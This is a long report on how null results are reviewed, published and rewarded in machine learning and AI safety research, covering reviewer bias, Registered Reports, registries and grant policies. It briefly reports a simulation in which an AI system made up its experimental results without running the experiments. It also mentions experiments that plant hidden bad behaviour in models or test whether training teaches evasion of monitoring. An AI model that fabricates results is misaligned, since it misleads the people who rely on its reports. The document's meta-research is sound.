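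Losing one point on average would matter more at a conference that rejects three quarters of its papers, where many submissions score close to the acceptance threshold.

Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, examined journal submissions and found that reviewers were more likely to recommend papers with significant results. Editors, however, were more likely to reject marginally significant results without review, and the whole process had little effect on the distribution of test statistics. The papers already had a suspicious cluster of results just past the significance threshold when they were submitted. Franco and colleagues likewise found that most of the loss of null results in the social sciences happened before submission.

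### What carries over to machine learning

The effect probably has the same direction in machine learning. Reviewers marked null results down in three quite different fields, and the economists did so at every career stage. There is no obvious reason for machine learning reviewers to differ.

The size of the penalty in economics can't be carried over to machine learning, partly because null results mean different things in the two fields. Economists who find that a grant did not help students have answered a question that governments ask, whereas a team that finds its new training method did not help has no useful method to offer. Some of the lower score would therefore reflect a real difference in usefulness rather than bias. The comparison with economics is closer for negative results about methods people already use.

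The economists misjudged precision even though they were shown the standard error. Machine learning reviewers may not see one, since significance tests are rare in at least some subfields, such as medical imaging. Reviewers who have to guess the precision of a null result may well underestimate it.

Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. In a 1977 experiment by Michael Mahoney, described in *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), reviewers read manuscripts with the same procedure but opposite results, and were much harsher when the result contradicted their own theoretical views. Conferences often assign a paper about a popular method to people who work on that method, so a null result may go to a reviewer who knows the subject well but has a motive to find fault.

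### Papers that another venue has rejected

The closest randomised experiment on machine learning reviewers varied the information they received about a paper's submission history, not the paper's result. Stelmakh and colleagues collected 19 papers that no conference or journal had yet accepted, and recruited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, most from five leading American universities. The recruits knew that good reviews could earn them a place as reviewers for ICML 2020, but not that they were taking part in an experiment. Each reviewed one paper, and some received a signal before reading it that a similar venue had rejected it.

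The 133 reviewers scored the supposedly rejected papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30), and of the individual criteria, they marked down quality the most. Because the signal was assigned at random, differences between the papers can't explain the gap. The result applies to novices, who do much of the reviewing. The researchers estimated that about 35% of ICML 2020 reviewers were fairly junior and had nominated themselves.

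A null result could face both penalties. If reviewers mark it down at the first venue, it is more likely to need a second, where reviewers who know of the rejection may mark it down again. Organisers can prevent the second penalty by hiding the paper's submission history from reviewers, as the Insights workshop does.

The trial can also be used to estimate how big an experiment on null results would have to be. Its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.27 points, so a trial of the same size that varied the result would have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of about 0.76 points (2.8 standard errors). Detecting a half-point penalty would take about 300 reviewers. Large conferences have thousands, but the organisers would have to give some of them a doctored paper without telling them, and those reviewers would spend hours on it instead of on real submissions.

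Some authors avoid conferences that publish rejected submissions because they fear that reviewers will hold the rejection against the paper when they resubmit it. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 authors, reviewers and organisers. Of the 2,187 authors who answered a question about this, 28.4% said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected submissions and their reviews, as ICLR does. Of the 411 people who gave a reason, 235 mentioned resubmission bias. Others worried that a wrong or outdated criticism would stay attached to the paper forever, or that a public rejection would damage a young researcher's reputation.

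The survey did not cover null results specifically. Authors of null results have more reason to worry than most, because they have more reason to expect rejection. The true share of authors who avoid such venues may also be higher than 28.4%, since invitations went to people involved in ICLR 2025 and would have missed researchers who always avoid them.

Only 27.1% of the respondents wanted conferences to release all rejected papers. NeurIPS lets authors decide whether to release theirs. This suits null results fairly well, because a team can keep the rejection private if it intends to submit elsewhere, or release the paper with its reviews without further effort if it has given up.

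### Advice to machine learning reviewers

Some organisers tell reviewers not to penalise null results. ACL Rolling Review, the NLP reviewing service, includes "The results are negative" in its list of common objections that sound like weaknesses but often aren't. It explains that a bias towards positive results feeds hype, and that the community needs to know when something systematically fails where people could expect it to work.

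Several other entries protect null results indirectly. Reviewers should not object that a method does not beat the best existing one unless the paper claims that it does. They should not demand an extra experiment unless the paper's claim depends on it. If the lie-detection team claims only that its detector failed on one model, a reviewer can suggest testing a second model but can't reject the paper for leaving it out. Reviewers also should not complain that a result is unsurprising, since many findings look obvious only in hindsight. The service and NeurIPS disagree on this point.

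The service also asks reviewers to read each paper at least twice. On the first, quick reading, they should consider the question and the method before looking at the results, so that hindsight and their own beliefs don't bias their view of the design. This is probably the most useful advice in the guidelines, though nobody can check whether reviewers follow it.

Since October 2024, authors have been able to report faulty reviews, and the area chair (who oversees a group of papers) considers these reports. But authors can only report what a reviewer has written down. In the orthopaedic experiment, the bias led reviewers to report more errors and give lower marks for methods, which is hard to tell from honest criticism.

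Null results also appear inside papers that report a success. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, suggested that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. Suppose one team tests three ideas separately and reports that one produced the whole gain and the other two did nothing. Another combines the same three ideas and gets the same gain, but never tests them separately. The first paper looks like one small idea with two failures and the second looks like three contributions, but Lipton and Steinhardt argue that reviewers should prefer the first.

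Special criteria for negative results are older than the NeurIPS category. In 2010, ACL, the main NLP conference, had a separate *Review form for LONG NEGATIVE RESULT research papers*. Nobody seems to have measured whether such forms and guidelines change the scores null results receive.

### Language models as reviewers

Some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews. Lee cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that detects machine-written text, that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were AI-generated. Conferences also use language models officially. At ICLR 2025, a language model commented on reviewers' drafts, and *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that 27% of the reviewers changed their reviews in response.

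Most tests of bias in these systems have looked at who wrote the paper. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected, and changed only the details of each paper's supposed author. All nine models favoured highly ranked universities. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated accepted papers higher under the stronger university in 25.2% of comparisons and higher under the weaker one in 7.4%, with ties in the rest. Senior researchers and people with long publication lists also did better. *Prestige over merit* is another audit of this kind of bias.

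Double-blind review can remove most of this bias by hiding the authors' names. A bias against null results would be harder to remove, because a reviewer judging a finished paper has to see the result.

Three findings bear on null results without settling anything:

- Language models are generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared machine-written and human reviews of ICLR papers. Of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 47 contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". The figure for human reviews was 44 out of 192. General leniency would raise the scores of null results too, but it gives them no advantage over other papers.
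- They may dislike critical content. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated rounds of submission, review and revision with 100 human-written papers and a set of machine-written ones. The model reviewers kept giving low scores to some human papers that discussed matters such as risk or fairness, even after several revisions, though human judges considered those papers valuable. Safety papers discuss risk constantly, so this could affect them whatever their results.
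- They may have absorbed publication bias from what they read. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey of the field, lists a preference for positive outcomes among the biases that models inherit from training data. It is a plausible suggestion more than a measurement of how models review null results.

In Li and colleagues' simulation, the system that wrote the machine-made papers predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, to save time. The model reviewers still preferred the machine-written paper to a human one on the same topic in 66% of comparisons, and the human one in 26%, which should worry anyone who relies on such reviewers.

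Nobody appears to have tested whether language models penalise null results. Lee has proposed a related experiment, which would compare the quality of reviews written by language models with and without reports of failures in the prompt, using the public reviews on OpenReview, the site many conferences use to manage reviewing. He suspects that a model trained mostly on successes learns too little about what flawed work looks like. The experiment would test whether failure reports help a model spot mistakes, not whether it marks down a sound null result.

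Testing directly whether language models penalise null results would be much cheaper than running the same test on human reviewers. Researchers could take published papers, write a second version of each in which the gain disappears but the standard error stays the same, and ask several models to score both. They would have to change the abstract, tables and discussion consistently. The same writer should redo both versions, because Li and colleagues found that the models favour machine-written prose. If a language model rewrote only the null version, its style might hide the penalty. Researchers would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models, and the nine that Macharla Vasu and colleagues examined are already well behind the strongest ones.

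### How Registered Reports work

Guidelines ask reviewers to ignore the result, but a journal can also make its decision before there is one. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommend that machine learning borrow this format, the Registered Report, from psychology. It works in five steps:

1. The authors write the introduction, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and submit them before running the experiment.
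2. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the methods can answer it. They can ask for changes, which the authors can still make cheaply.
3. The editor accepts the paper in principle, which is a promise to publish it whatever the result.
4. The authors run the experiment as planned. They can add other analyses but must label them as exploratory.
5. Reviewers read the finished paper and check that the authors followed the plan and drew justified conclusions. They can't reject it because the result is null.

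The lie-detection team would have started by stating that it wanted a gain of 5 percentage points, which simple method it would compare against, how many settings it would try, and how many test items it would use. A reviewer might have replied that a 2-point gain would also be worth having, and asked for a test that could rule one out. If the team's detector and the simple method disagree on 10% of items, about 2,000 items would give an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point gain when the true gain is zero. Another reviewer might have asked for lies on new topics. The team would then have collected them from the start and would know whether its detector had learned to recognise topics, which it later needed to know for a good workshop paper.

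The format removes the null result penalty from the decision to publish, because reviewers can't penalise a result that doesn't exist yet. It also gives authors less reason to abandon a null result, because their paper is accepted before they know the outcome. In the *Economic Journal* version of their paper, Chopra and colleagues (2024) also recommend review before the results are known.

Preregistration alone does much less to get null results published. Authors publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before the experiment, but they submit the paper in the usual way afterwards, and reviewers see the result. A reviewer can still turn down a null result, and an author can still decide not to write it up. Preregistration mainly keeps authors honest, because readers can use the public plan to catch selective reporting and hypotheses that authors formed after seeing the results but presented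 as if they had started with them. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to the first practice and 54% to the second.

### What happened to positive results in psychology

If ordinary publishing hides null results, Registered Reports should contain more of them. In 2021 Anne Scheel and co-authors compared the two in psychology by checking whether the first hypothesis in each paper was supported. It was supported in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

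Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with bias. Researchers who feel sure of a result don't need a guarantee of publication, so the format attracts people with riskier hypotheses. Many early Registered Reports also tried to repeat earlier findings, often ones that other researchers doubted. The hypotheses in the two groups of papers may therefore not have been equally likely to be true.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap the choice of hypotheses could explain. Suppose that experiments give a positive result for 90% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If a share t of the hypotheses is true, the share of positive results is 0.9t + 0.05(1 − t). Since 44% of the results in the Registered Reports were positive, about 46% of their hypotheses would have been true. If 80% of the hypotheses in standard papers were true, 73% of their results should have been positive. The choice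 of hypotheses would then account for 29 points of the 52-point gap, and the other 23 would come from unpublished null results or from analyses that authors adjusted until something was significant.

The 80% is invented, but under these assumptions no choice of hypotheses can explain the whole gap. Even if every hypothesis in the standard papers were true, only 90% of the results would be positive. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need to test almost only true hypotheses, with experiments that detect nearly every true effect.

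### Preregistration in machine learning

NeurIPS hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, using a format close to a Registered Report. Reviewers assessed proposals for experiments, and researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments and could publish the outcomes in archival proceedings. In 2021, Bell and Kampman cited several such workshops at major conferences as a sign that the field was trying the idea. But NeurIPS does not appear to have held another since, and neither its main track nor TMLR adopted the format. Nobody seems to have compared the workshops' results with those of ordinary papers, so there is no equivalent of the 96% and 44% from psychology.

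Nobody has studied why the practice did not spread, but several explanations are plausible.

Much machine learning research is exploratory, and researchers can't list in advance the changes they will think of. Bell and Kampman acknowledge that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational work. They suggest registering the range of settings to be searched, or the procedure for choosing among them, and clearly separating exploration from the final test. They also recommend reporting results for every reasonable choice of settings. This would be particularly helpful for null results, since it addresses the objection that the team tuned its method badly.

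Another difficulty is that a machine learning team can run its experiment in an afternoon, see that the method works, and then submit it as a proposal. Reviewers would have no way of knowing, and the registered papers would fill up with results that their authors already had. This is less of a problem in psychology, where researchers can't easily recruit 500 people in secret before submitting a plan.

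The format also takes more of reviewers' time, because they assess each paper twice, first as a plan and then as a finished paper. Gencoglu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that reviewers suggest improvements to the experimental methods, but conceded that their process would not suit every machine learning paper, mostly because good reviewers are scarce. Submissions have grown enormously since then. Authors would also have to wait weeks or months for approval before running anything, while competitors could run the same experiment and post the results on arXiv.

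Finally, the researchers who could make this format popular have the least use for it. The format guarantees publication whatever the result, but a team that expects to beat the baseline won't wait three months for that guarantee.

These objections are weaker when an experiment is expensive and its main question is clear beforehand. Bell and Kampman note that early feedback should be especially welcome as computing costs rise. Suppose a team is about to spend half a million dollars on one training run, or to recruit several hundred people to study whether a model helps them detect sabotage. The team can't secretly run the experiment first, and it would lose a great deal if it discovered a design flaw afterwards. Some safety research meets these conditions, but most small abandoned projects don't.

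### A registry for safety experiments

Aaron Scher suggested applying the idea to AI safety in a forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans to a public registry, ideally linked to a journal that deliberately accepts negative and neutral results, so that they would be guaranteed publication whatever they found.

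Scher hoped that the registry would help researchers avoid repeating each other's work. He also thought that automated researchers might one day read thousands of small studies, including failed ones, to forecast how AI systems will behave, which seemed more speculative when he wrote it than it does now. Scher does not mention that a registry would also provide a partial list of the machine learning experiments that people started, including those that led to no paper.

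He raises objections to the proposal. Readers learn little from the failure of a team they don't trust, so the registry would need reviewers to enforce a minimum standard, and the people best able to do this may have better uses for their time. Reviewing plans wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even with a sound plan, the code could have a bug.

Scher also worried that a registry could reveal dangerous knowledge. If a team registers a plan to test whether a particular kind of training teaches models to evade monitoring, and then publishes nothing, outsiders may guess that it worked. If the registry leaves such projects out, the gaps in an otherwise complete list may point to them. Scher thought this argument might be too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field. The risk seems real for a few projects but negligible for most, and a registry could let teams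 keep a plan sealed until they publish.

Other objections were more practical. Laboratories would keep some of their work private. The registry would be useful only if many researchers took part, and writing up a failure might not be worth a researcher's effort if the people they want to reach don't respect the venue. Scher could not tell whether a registry would lead researchers to choose more similar projects, by following each other's plans, or more varied ones, by no longer all starting with the same bad idea.

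He concluded that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given its costs and its chances of success. He preferred cheaper measures, such as having well-known researchers argue publicly for publishing negative results, or giving people small grants to write them up. He still seems right about a full registry with reviewers. A minimal version would take almost no effort, since a team can post a dated one-page plan on a forum before starting. But the plan would not oblige anyone to accept the paper, or the team to write it.

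## How employers and funders count null results

Researchers are more likely to write up a failed experiment if they expect the paper to help them get hired, promoted or funded. University committees mostly count publications, while AI laboratories consider whether an applicant can do the job and funders consider whether a researcher used the last grant well. They rarely publish their reasons for individual decisions, so most of the evidence on how they treat null results comes from written policies and researchers' own accounts.

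### University committees

Hiring and promotion committees in machine learning usually give the most credit for papers at the main conferences and in respected journals. Workshop papers count for much less, even archival ones, and forum posts count for little or nothing. This is the common understanding in the field, but few departments publish exact rules, and the weights probably differ between committees.

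A committee that judges papers by venue has no reason to mark down a result for being null. A paper accepted under the Negative Results type at NeurIPS is listed on a CV in the same way as a NeurIPS paper about a new method. Null results are at a disadvantage because few of them reach such venues. If the lie-detection team includes a PhD student who wants an academic job, the student would probably gain more from a narrow paper in TMLR than from a forum post, even if far more people read the post.

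Some universities and funders want to change what committees count. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), whose members are mostly European, asks them to rely less on journal prestige and citation counts. One of its working groups keeps a catalogue of experiments that members could try. The Experiments in Assessment working group's *Evaluating negative and null results*, a catalogue entry last updated in March 2026, contains several ideas for hiring, promotion and funding:

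- Evaluators could ask candidates for null results and formally treat them as research output.
- They could give credit for preprints that report null results.
- They could use the ratio of published negative results to positive ones as a sign of creativity or willingness to take risks.
- They could give credit for preregistration, or funders could require it before they sign a contract.
- Funders could accept a final report that contains only null results and still pay the last instalment of the grant.

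These are suggestions for trials. The entry gives no example of a university that has tried one, and its section on how to measure success is empty.

The ratio looks like the weakest idea, at least for machine learning. Two researchers who have each published five positive and five negative results have the same ratio, even if one's failures come from testing bold ideas and the other's from buggy code. Researchers can also easily raise the ratio on purpose when a failed experiment takes an afternoon. The working group leaves open whether researchers should list all their null results or only the most relevant. In machine learning they would have to list only the most relevant, because a full list could run to hundreds and no committee would read it.

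The working group expects resistance. Universities care about papers in prestigious journals partly because those papers affect their rankings, and funders have to show the public that their money has an impact. Evaluators would also need training to judge null results. The group suggests that researchers who worry nobody will cite a null result include it as an additional section of another paper. This takes little extra work, but other researchers are less likely to find the result there than in a paper of its own.

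### Whether null results hurt careers

The Springer Nature survey is the largest source on what researchers fear about publishing null results and what happened to those who published them. In *The state of null results*, Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025), who all work for the publisher, analysed answers from 11,069 researchers in 166 countries. They defined a null result as an outcome that does not confirm the desired hypothesis, and gave as one example a new method that brings no significant improvement.

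About 53% of the respondents had worked on a project that produced only or mostly null results. The later questions went to 7,057 people who had generated null results, which is more than 53% of the sample, so the two figures must be based on somewhat different counts. Of the 7,057, 68% had shared their null results or tried to, often just by talking to colleagues or presenting at a conference. About 30% had submitted a manuscript to a journal, and 6% had posted a preprint.

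These percentages are shares of researchers, not of results, so someone who submitted only one of ten null results counts as having submitted. The share of null results that ever reached a journal is therefore probably well below 30%.

The survey also covered 1,489 researchers who had null results and thought it important to share them, but had never tried to do so. Of these, 69% thought that journals were unlikely to accept a null result, and 32% saw no incentive to share one. Smaller shares expected harm, with 21% thinking that their peers might view them negatively, 16% worrying about embarrassment, and 13% fearing damage to their career.

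The researchers who did publish mostly had better experiences. Of the 1,228 whose most recent null manuscript a journal had accepted, 20% said publishing it had helped their career and 6% said it had hurt. Another 5% thought it had lowered their citation metrics, and 3% said it had damaged their reputation in the field.

This comparison leaves out the people with the worst experiences. The 1,228 don't include researchers whose manuscripts no journal accepted. Emery and colleagues also included only people who had published in a peer-reviewed journal and expected to publish again, so the survey missed anyone who had left research for lack of publications. The 20% and 6% are reasonable evidence that a published null result seldom ruins a career, but they don't show whether the months spent on it would have brought more benefit elsewhere.

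One respondent, a biology student in Norway, said that publishing a null result had helped them get a PhD position. Another, a physics professor in the United States, lost a grant because they had shown that a celebrated method from a famous group was unreliable in some cases. Other researchers now cite the paper often, but the professor said it had only hurt their own career. A social scientist reported personal tension with a research group that promotes a measure that had repeatedly produced null results.

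The last two cases concern existing methods. Negative results of this kind may be easier to publish, but they can offend the method's inventor, who may later review the author's grant application. When a team's own new method fails, nobody outside the team has a reason to be offended.

In a third case, a materials scientist published data showing that researchers were pursuing one way of removing sulphur from coal only because of false positives. Work in that area essentially stopped, so hardly anybody was left to cite the paper. The paper improved the scientist's reputation as a careful researcher, but a committee that looked only at citations would have wrongly concluded that it had little influence.

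Among survey respondents with null results, 59% of early-career researchers had shared them or tried to, compared with 75% of senior researchers. Emery and colleagues point out that senior researchers have had more null results to share. Early-career researchers may also be more reluctant to spend time on a null result because they still have to get past hiring committees, but the survey can't separate the two explanations.

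Support from an employer or funder seems to make only a small difference to whether researchers share null results. Of all respondents, 55% knew of no such support. Among those who knew of some and had null results, 72% had shared them and 34% had submitted a manuscript, each only four points higher than among everyone with null results. Part of this gap may exist because people who want to publish a null result go looking for support.

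The survey's results may not carry over to machine learning. Medicine made up 26% of the sample and biology 20%, and there was no category for computer science. Engineering, at 12%, is probably the closest field, and 36% of the engineers and materials scientists had never tried to share their null results, against 25% of all respondents. Posting preprints is routine in machine learning, but only 6% in the survey had posted one, so their habits seem quite different. Springer Nature also recruited through its own websites, mailing lists and social media, and people who care about null results were probably more likely to answer.

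The second is the publisher's interest. Springer Nature makes money from journal articles, and the white paper names the company's own journals as suitable places for null results. *Researcher Riddle*, a quiz on the company's community site about a well-designed study that finds no effect, also directs readers to Springer Nature titles such as *BMC Research Notes*. The quiz's correct answer is to submit a manuscript. It marks as wrong the option of mentioning the result briefly in a later paper, which is close to what the CoARA group suggests. There is a good argument for a full report, since a passing mention leaves out the methods, but the publisher also earns nothing from a preprint or a forum post. This doesn't make the survey figures false, but the white paper is not a neutral source on whether a journal is the best place for a null result.

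### AI laboratories and safety organisations

The survey contains little about AI companies. Only 4% of the respondents worked in industry and 2% for non-profit organisations, in all fields combined.

A hiring manager who reads an account of a failed project could give credit for the null result itself, because it is useful to know that the method doesn't work. The manager could also give credit for the skill that the write-up shows, such as choosing a strong baseline, stopping at a sensible point and judging how much the failure proves. If the manager would have rated an equally careful account of a success by the same applicant at least as highly, the credit was for skill.

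Employers probably credit null results far more often as evidence of skill than for the findings themselves. Once a team has published the failure of its lie detector, any laboratory can use the finding without hiring anyone from the team. It would hire a team member for what they could do on the next project. The finding itself could matter if the laboratory were working on the same method, since the applicant would know details that the paper left out.

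A failed project can show some skills unusually well. A successful result can come from good judgement, but also from a weak baseline or a lucky setting. An author who looks for a better baseline and reports that it eliminated the gain has shown that they check their own work even when they would rather not.

Some organisations look for this sort of judgement. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, has a stream in which fellows help to investigate grants for a large safety funder. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellow's tasks will depend on strengths such as technical ability and the quality of their strategic opinions. A thoughtful account of why a project failed could be evidence of both. But this is an inference from one placement's description, which gives no evidence of how its mentors select fellows.

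An employer that accepts blog posts or code in place of papers makes it easier for a failed project to count, because most failed projects never become papers. But a manager may still prefer posts that report a success. There seems to be no public record of a laboratory hiring or rejecting someone because of a null result.

Individual careers are hard to interpret too. Boris the Brave was working with Redwood Research soon after he reported his failed projects, but he also had useful results, so outsiders can't tell whether the report helped, hurt or made no difference.

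Managers at a laboratory can give an employee credit for a null result that is never published, since an internal memo is enough to stop colleagues from repeating the experiment. The rest of the field then doesn't learn of the result. Some employers also forbid publication. In the Springer Nature survey, 9% of the researchers who had never tried to share their null results said that their institution or funder did not permit it. Those answers came mostly from universities and hospitals, and companies with trade secrets to protect are probably stricter.

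### Coefficient Giving

Funders could require a report on every project they pay for, whatever its outcome. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025. It does not require formal written reports by default, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. The staff member who investigated the grant usually gets in touch about every six months, by phone or with a form, to discuss progress and difficulties. Smaller grants may involve no check-ins.

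The law typically requires Coefficient Giving or its partners to collect a brief report on grants to individuals, companies and some foreign organisations. An independent researcher whose project failed may therefore have to report on it, but to the funder rather than to other researchers.

These light requirements save everyone time, and researchers may be more honest about failure on a phone call than in a published report. But only the funder learns about a failure reported by phone.

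When a grant is about to end, a grant investigator considers the progress since the last decision and the case for another round. Coefficient Giving does not specify how a null result counts toward progress, and that probably depends on what the researcher wants to do next. Suppose the team whose lists of flaws failed to help a weak supervisor applies for more money. The failure supports the new application if the team can show that it ruled out a useful gain and proposes to test whether the supervisor could use even perfect lists. Reporting only that the method did not work gives the funder no reason to continue.

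The funder's last big call for technical work gives a better idea of which null results it wants. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million on 21 research areas over five months. The topics it favoured included stress tests of current alignment methods. For example, researchers might plant hidden bad behaviour in a model and check whether standard safety training removes it. Open Philanthropy also noted that interpretability methods had rarely outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals, and asked for ways to find features without sparse autoencoders.

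The funder was willing to pay people to show that existing methods fail. Researchers running a stress test hope to find such a failure, so the null result is that the safety method survives. This result is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have planted behaviour that was too easy to remove. To make it informative, they would need to show that their test can expose a method known to be weak.

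The call offered only indirect help for other null results. It listed several types of grant, from computing costs to start-up money for new organisations, but none for writing up a project that had already ended. A typical project grant covered salaries for six months to two years, which leaves time to write up a failure if the researchers plan for it.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a coalition of governments, companies and charities that funds alignment research. According to the project's home page, the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each. Applications are closed. The institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but expects to offer other academic grants.

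The AI Security Institute asks for much more reporting than Coefficient Giving. According to its *How to apply*, the institute pays grants monthly, after the work is done and the researchers have reported on agreed milestones. At the end, the researchers submit a final report, and the project team checks whether they achieved all the agreed outcomes.

Whether a null result counts as a missed target depends largely on how the researchers word the outcomes they promise. A lie-detection team could promise "a detector that beats the simple method by 5 percentage points", and would miss its target if the detector failed. It could instead promise "a test of whether the detector beats the simple method by 5 points, precise enough to rule out a gain of that size if there is none", and would then meet its target whatever the result. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification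 Questions* (2025) lists experiments and code as acceptable deliverables, alongside research papers and prototypes, so the second wording should be possible.

Stopping early is riskier. Researchers who can't complete a project must tell the institute, which then holds a formal review. It may end the funding or ask for part of the money back unless they give valid reasons. The institute does not say whether early evidence that a method will fail is a valid reason. Researchers who suspect that it isn't may go on with a hopeless method for three more months instead of stopping to write up what they have learned. The institute does not appear to have published any case in which it asked for a refund, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it applies the rule.

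The institute recommended four to six months for the projects it funds directly, and expects researchers to finish all their activities within the agreed period. A team that discovers in the fifth month that its method doesn't work has almost no paid time left to find out why, and that explanation is what workshops and conferences want most.

The final report goes to the project team. The institute decides about publication case by case, and warns that projects with venture capital behind them may have to protect commercial information. A start-up looking for investors has a reason to keep quiet about a failure. The institute expects applicants to explain how they will share their findings, so a team could promise in its application to post a preprint whatever the result.

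A null result can also help with the next application, though mainly for newcomers. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants to list their five most relevant outputs, which can include preprints and products as well as publications. An established researcher with thirty papers is unlikely to list a failed experiment, but a newcomer with no papers may have little else. The institute says it is less likely to fund people without evidence of having delivered work in the field, and a careful preprint about a failed project is at least some evidence.

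The selection criteria do not mention null results. They favour original proposals that go beyond incremental improvements and lead to clear, tangible outputs. A plan to repeat a doubtful experiment would do poorly on originality. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000. Its grantees report progress against performance metrics, so the wording of the targets matters there too.

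### Small grants and public reports

The Long-Term Future Fund supported many small projects, including one in 2024 that needed only $1,500 for computing, but it has now closed. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces that a new Transformative AI Fund will replace it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the old fund began in 2017, when few others paid for AI safety work, and that the field has changed a great deal since. The managers planned to give about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to the new fund.

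The old fund came closer than most to reporting publicly on its grants, because its managers published who received money and why. But Bergal, Habryka and colleagues noted in *July 2021* that grantees could now choose not to appear in the public reports. That protects people's privacy, but a researcher who expects to fail has the most reason to opt out.

The reports occasionally included outcomes. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, a manager summarised a student's progress report. The student had produced several new publications that attracted favourable media coverage, won places on four of the six PhD programmes they applied to, and graduated early enough to need less than the full grant. These are all conventional successes. This entry shows which results the managers thought worth telling donors about, but one entry can't show that they ignored failures.

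Adding a short note to each entry on what didn't work would have taken almost no effort and reached readers interested in the same projects. The new fund could ask for these notes.

*AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, a forum post by someone who advises donors, makes a more demanding proposal. Donor and grantee would agree on indicators in writing before the money goes out, the grantee would put a probability on each, and the two would score them once a year. The post argues that donors estimate a grant's impact before they pay but rarely check afterwards. In one case, a grantee boasted of making 20 policy recommendations. The adviser pressed for detail and learned that governments or companies had adopted only a fifth of them, even in part.

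The post is about policy work, but stating probabilities in advance would be particularly helpful for experiments that fail. If the lie-detection team had given its method a 30% chance of beating the simple one by 5 points, it would have told the funder that failure was likely. After ten such forecasts, the funder could check whether about three had come true, and could trust a researcher whose odds were accurate even if most of the projects failed. Researchers might respond by giving every project low odds, so the funder would have to reward accurate forecasts and not just results that beat them. It would also have to keep funding ideas with a 30% chance, or applicants would start to overstate their odds.

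## Whether it pays to write up an abandoned safety project

A researcher who abandons a safety project can write it up or start on the next one. The write-up takes the author's time but mostly benefits other researchers, so its value to the author and its value to them need separate calculations.

### What the author gets

Writing up a project pays for the author if

p × V + B > C

where p is the chance that a venue accepts the paper, V is the career value of an accepted paper, B is any other benefit, such as expert comments or a piece of work to show an employer, and C is the number of hours the write-up takes. Those hours have a cost because the author could spend them on the next project. To allow for this, V and B are also in hours. V is the amount of new research that would, on average, earn the same reward.

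Suppose a new project takes 600 hours, including the paper, and has a 30% chance of ending in a main-conference paper. That averages one paper per 2,000 hours, so V is 2,000. If writing up the abandoned project for the same conference takes another 250 hours and B is zero, doing so is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 12.5%.

NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2025. Economists surveyed by Chopra and colleagues thought a null result was about three quarters as likely to be published as a positive one. If the same ratio held at NeurIPS, a null result would have about a 19% chance of acceptance. A sound negative result about a popular method may therefore be worth writing up. A paper on a new method that failed has to convince reviewers that the result is surprising and significant, so its chance is probably well below 12.5%.

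A workshop paper that takes 60 hours and has a 70% chance of acceptance is worth writing if the author values an accepted paper at least as much as 86 hours of new research. That seems plausible for a newcomer with no publications but doubtful for someone with thirty. A forum post doesn't have to be accepted but has little career value, so it is worth writing only if the comments and goodwill justify the roughly ten hours it takes.

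### What other researchers get

The benefit to everyone else is roughly N × q × H, where N is the number of groups that would otherwise try the idea, q is the chance that each finds and believes the report, and H is the hours each then saves.

The table shows three ways of writing up the same failure when H is 200. All the numbers are assumptions. The net gain is the hours other groups save minus the hours the author spends.

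| Outlet | Author's hours | q | Hours saved, N = 5 | Net gain, N = 2 | Net gain, N = 5 | Net gain, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 10 | 0.3 | 300 | 110 | 290 | 1,190 |
| Workshop paper | 60 | 0.4 | 400 | 100 | 340 | 1,540 |
| Main-conference paper | 250 | 0.6 | 600 | −10 | 350 | 2,150 |

The forum post is best when only one or two groups would try the idea, the workshop paper when three or four would, and the conference paper when five or more would, though at five its advantage is slight.

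The ranking at N = 5 could easily change. If the forum post's q rose from 0.3 to 0.37, perhaps because the author linked working code, its net gain would be 360 hours, more than either paper's. The table also assumes that the venues accept the papers. Suppose the conference accepts 25% and the workshop 70%, and that authors post rejected papers online, where they do only as well as a forum post. The conference paper's net gain then falls to 125 hours and the workshop paper's to 310.

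A team with many abandoned projects should also consider how much time each hour of writing saves other groups. In the 250 hours one conference paper takes, the team could write 25 forum posts, which at N = 5 would save other groups 7,500 hours instead of 600. If the team has that many projects to write up, the conference paper is a poor use of time unless many more groups want to know about that particular failure.

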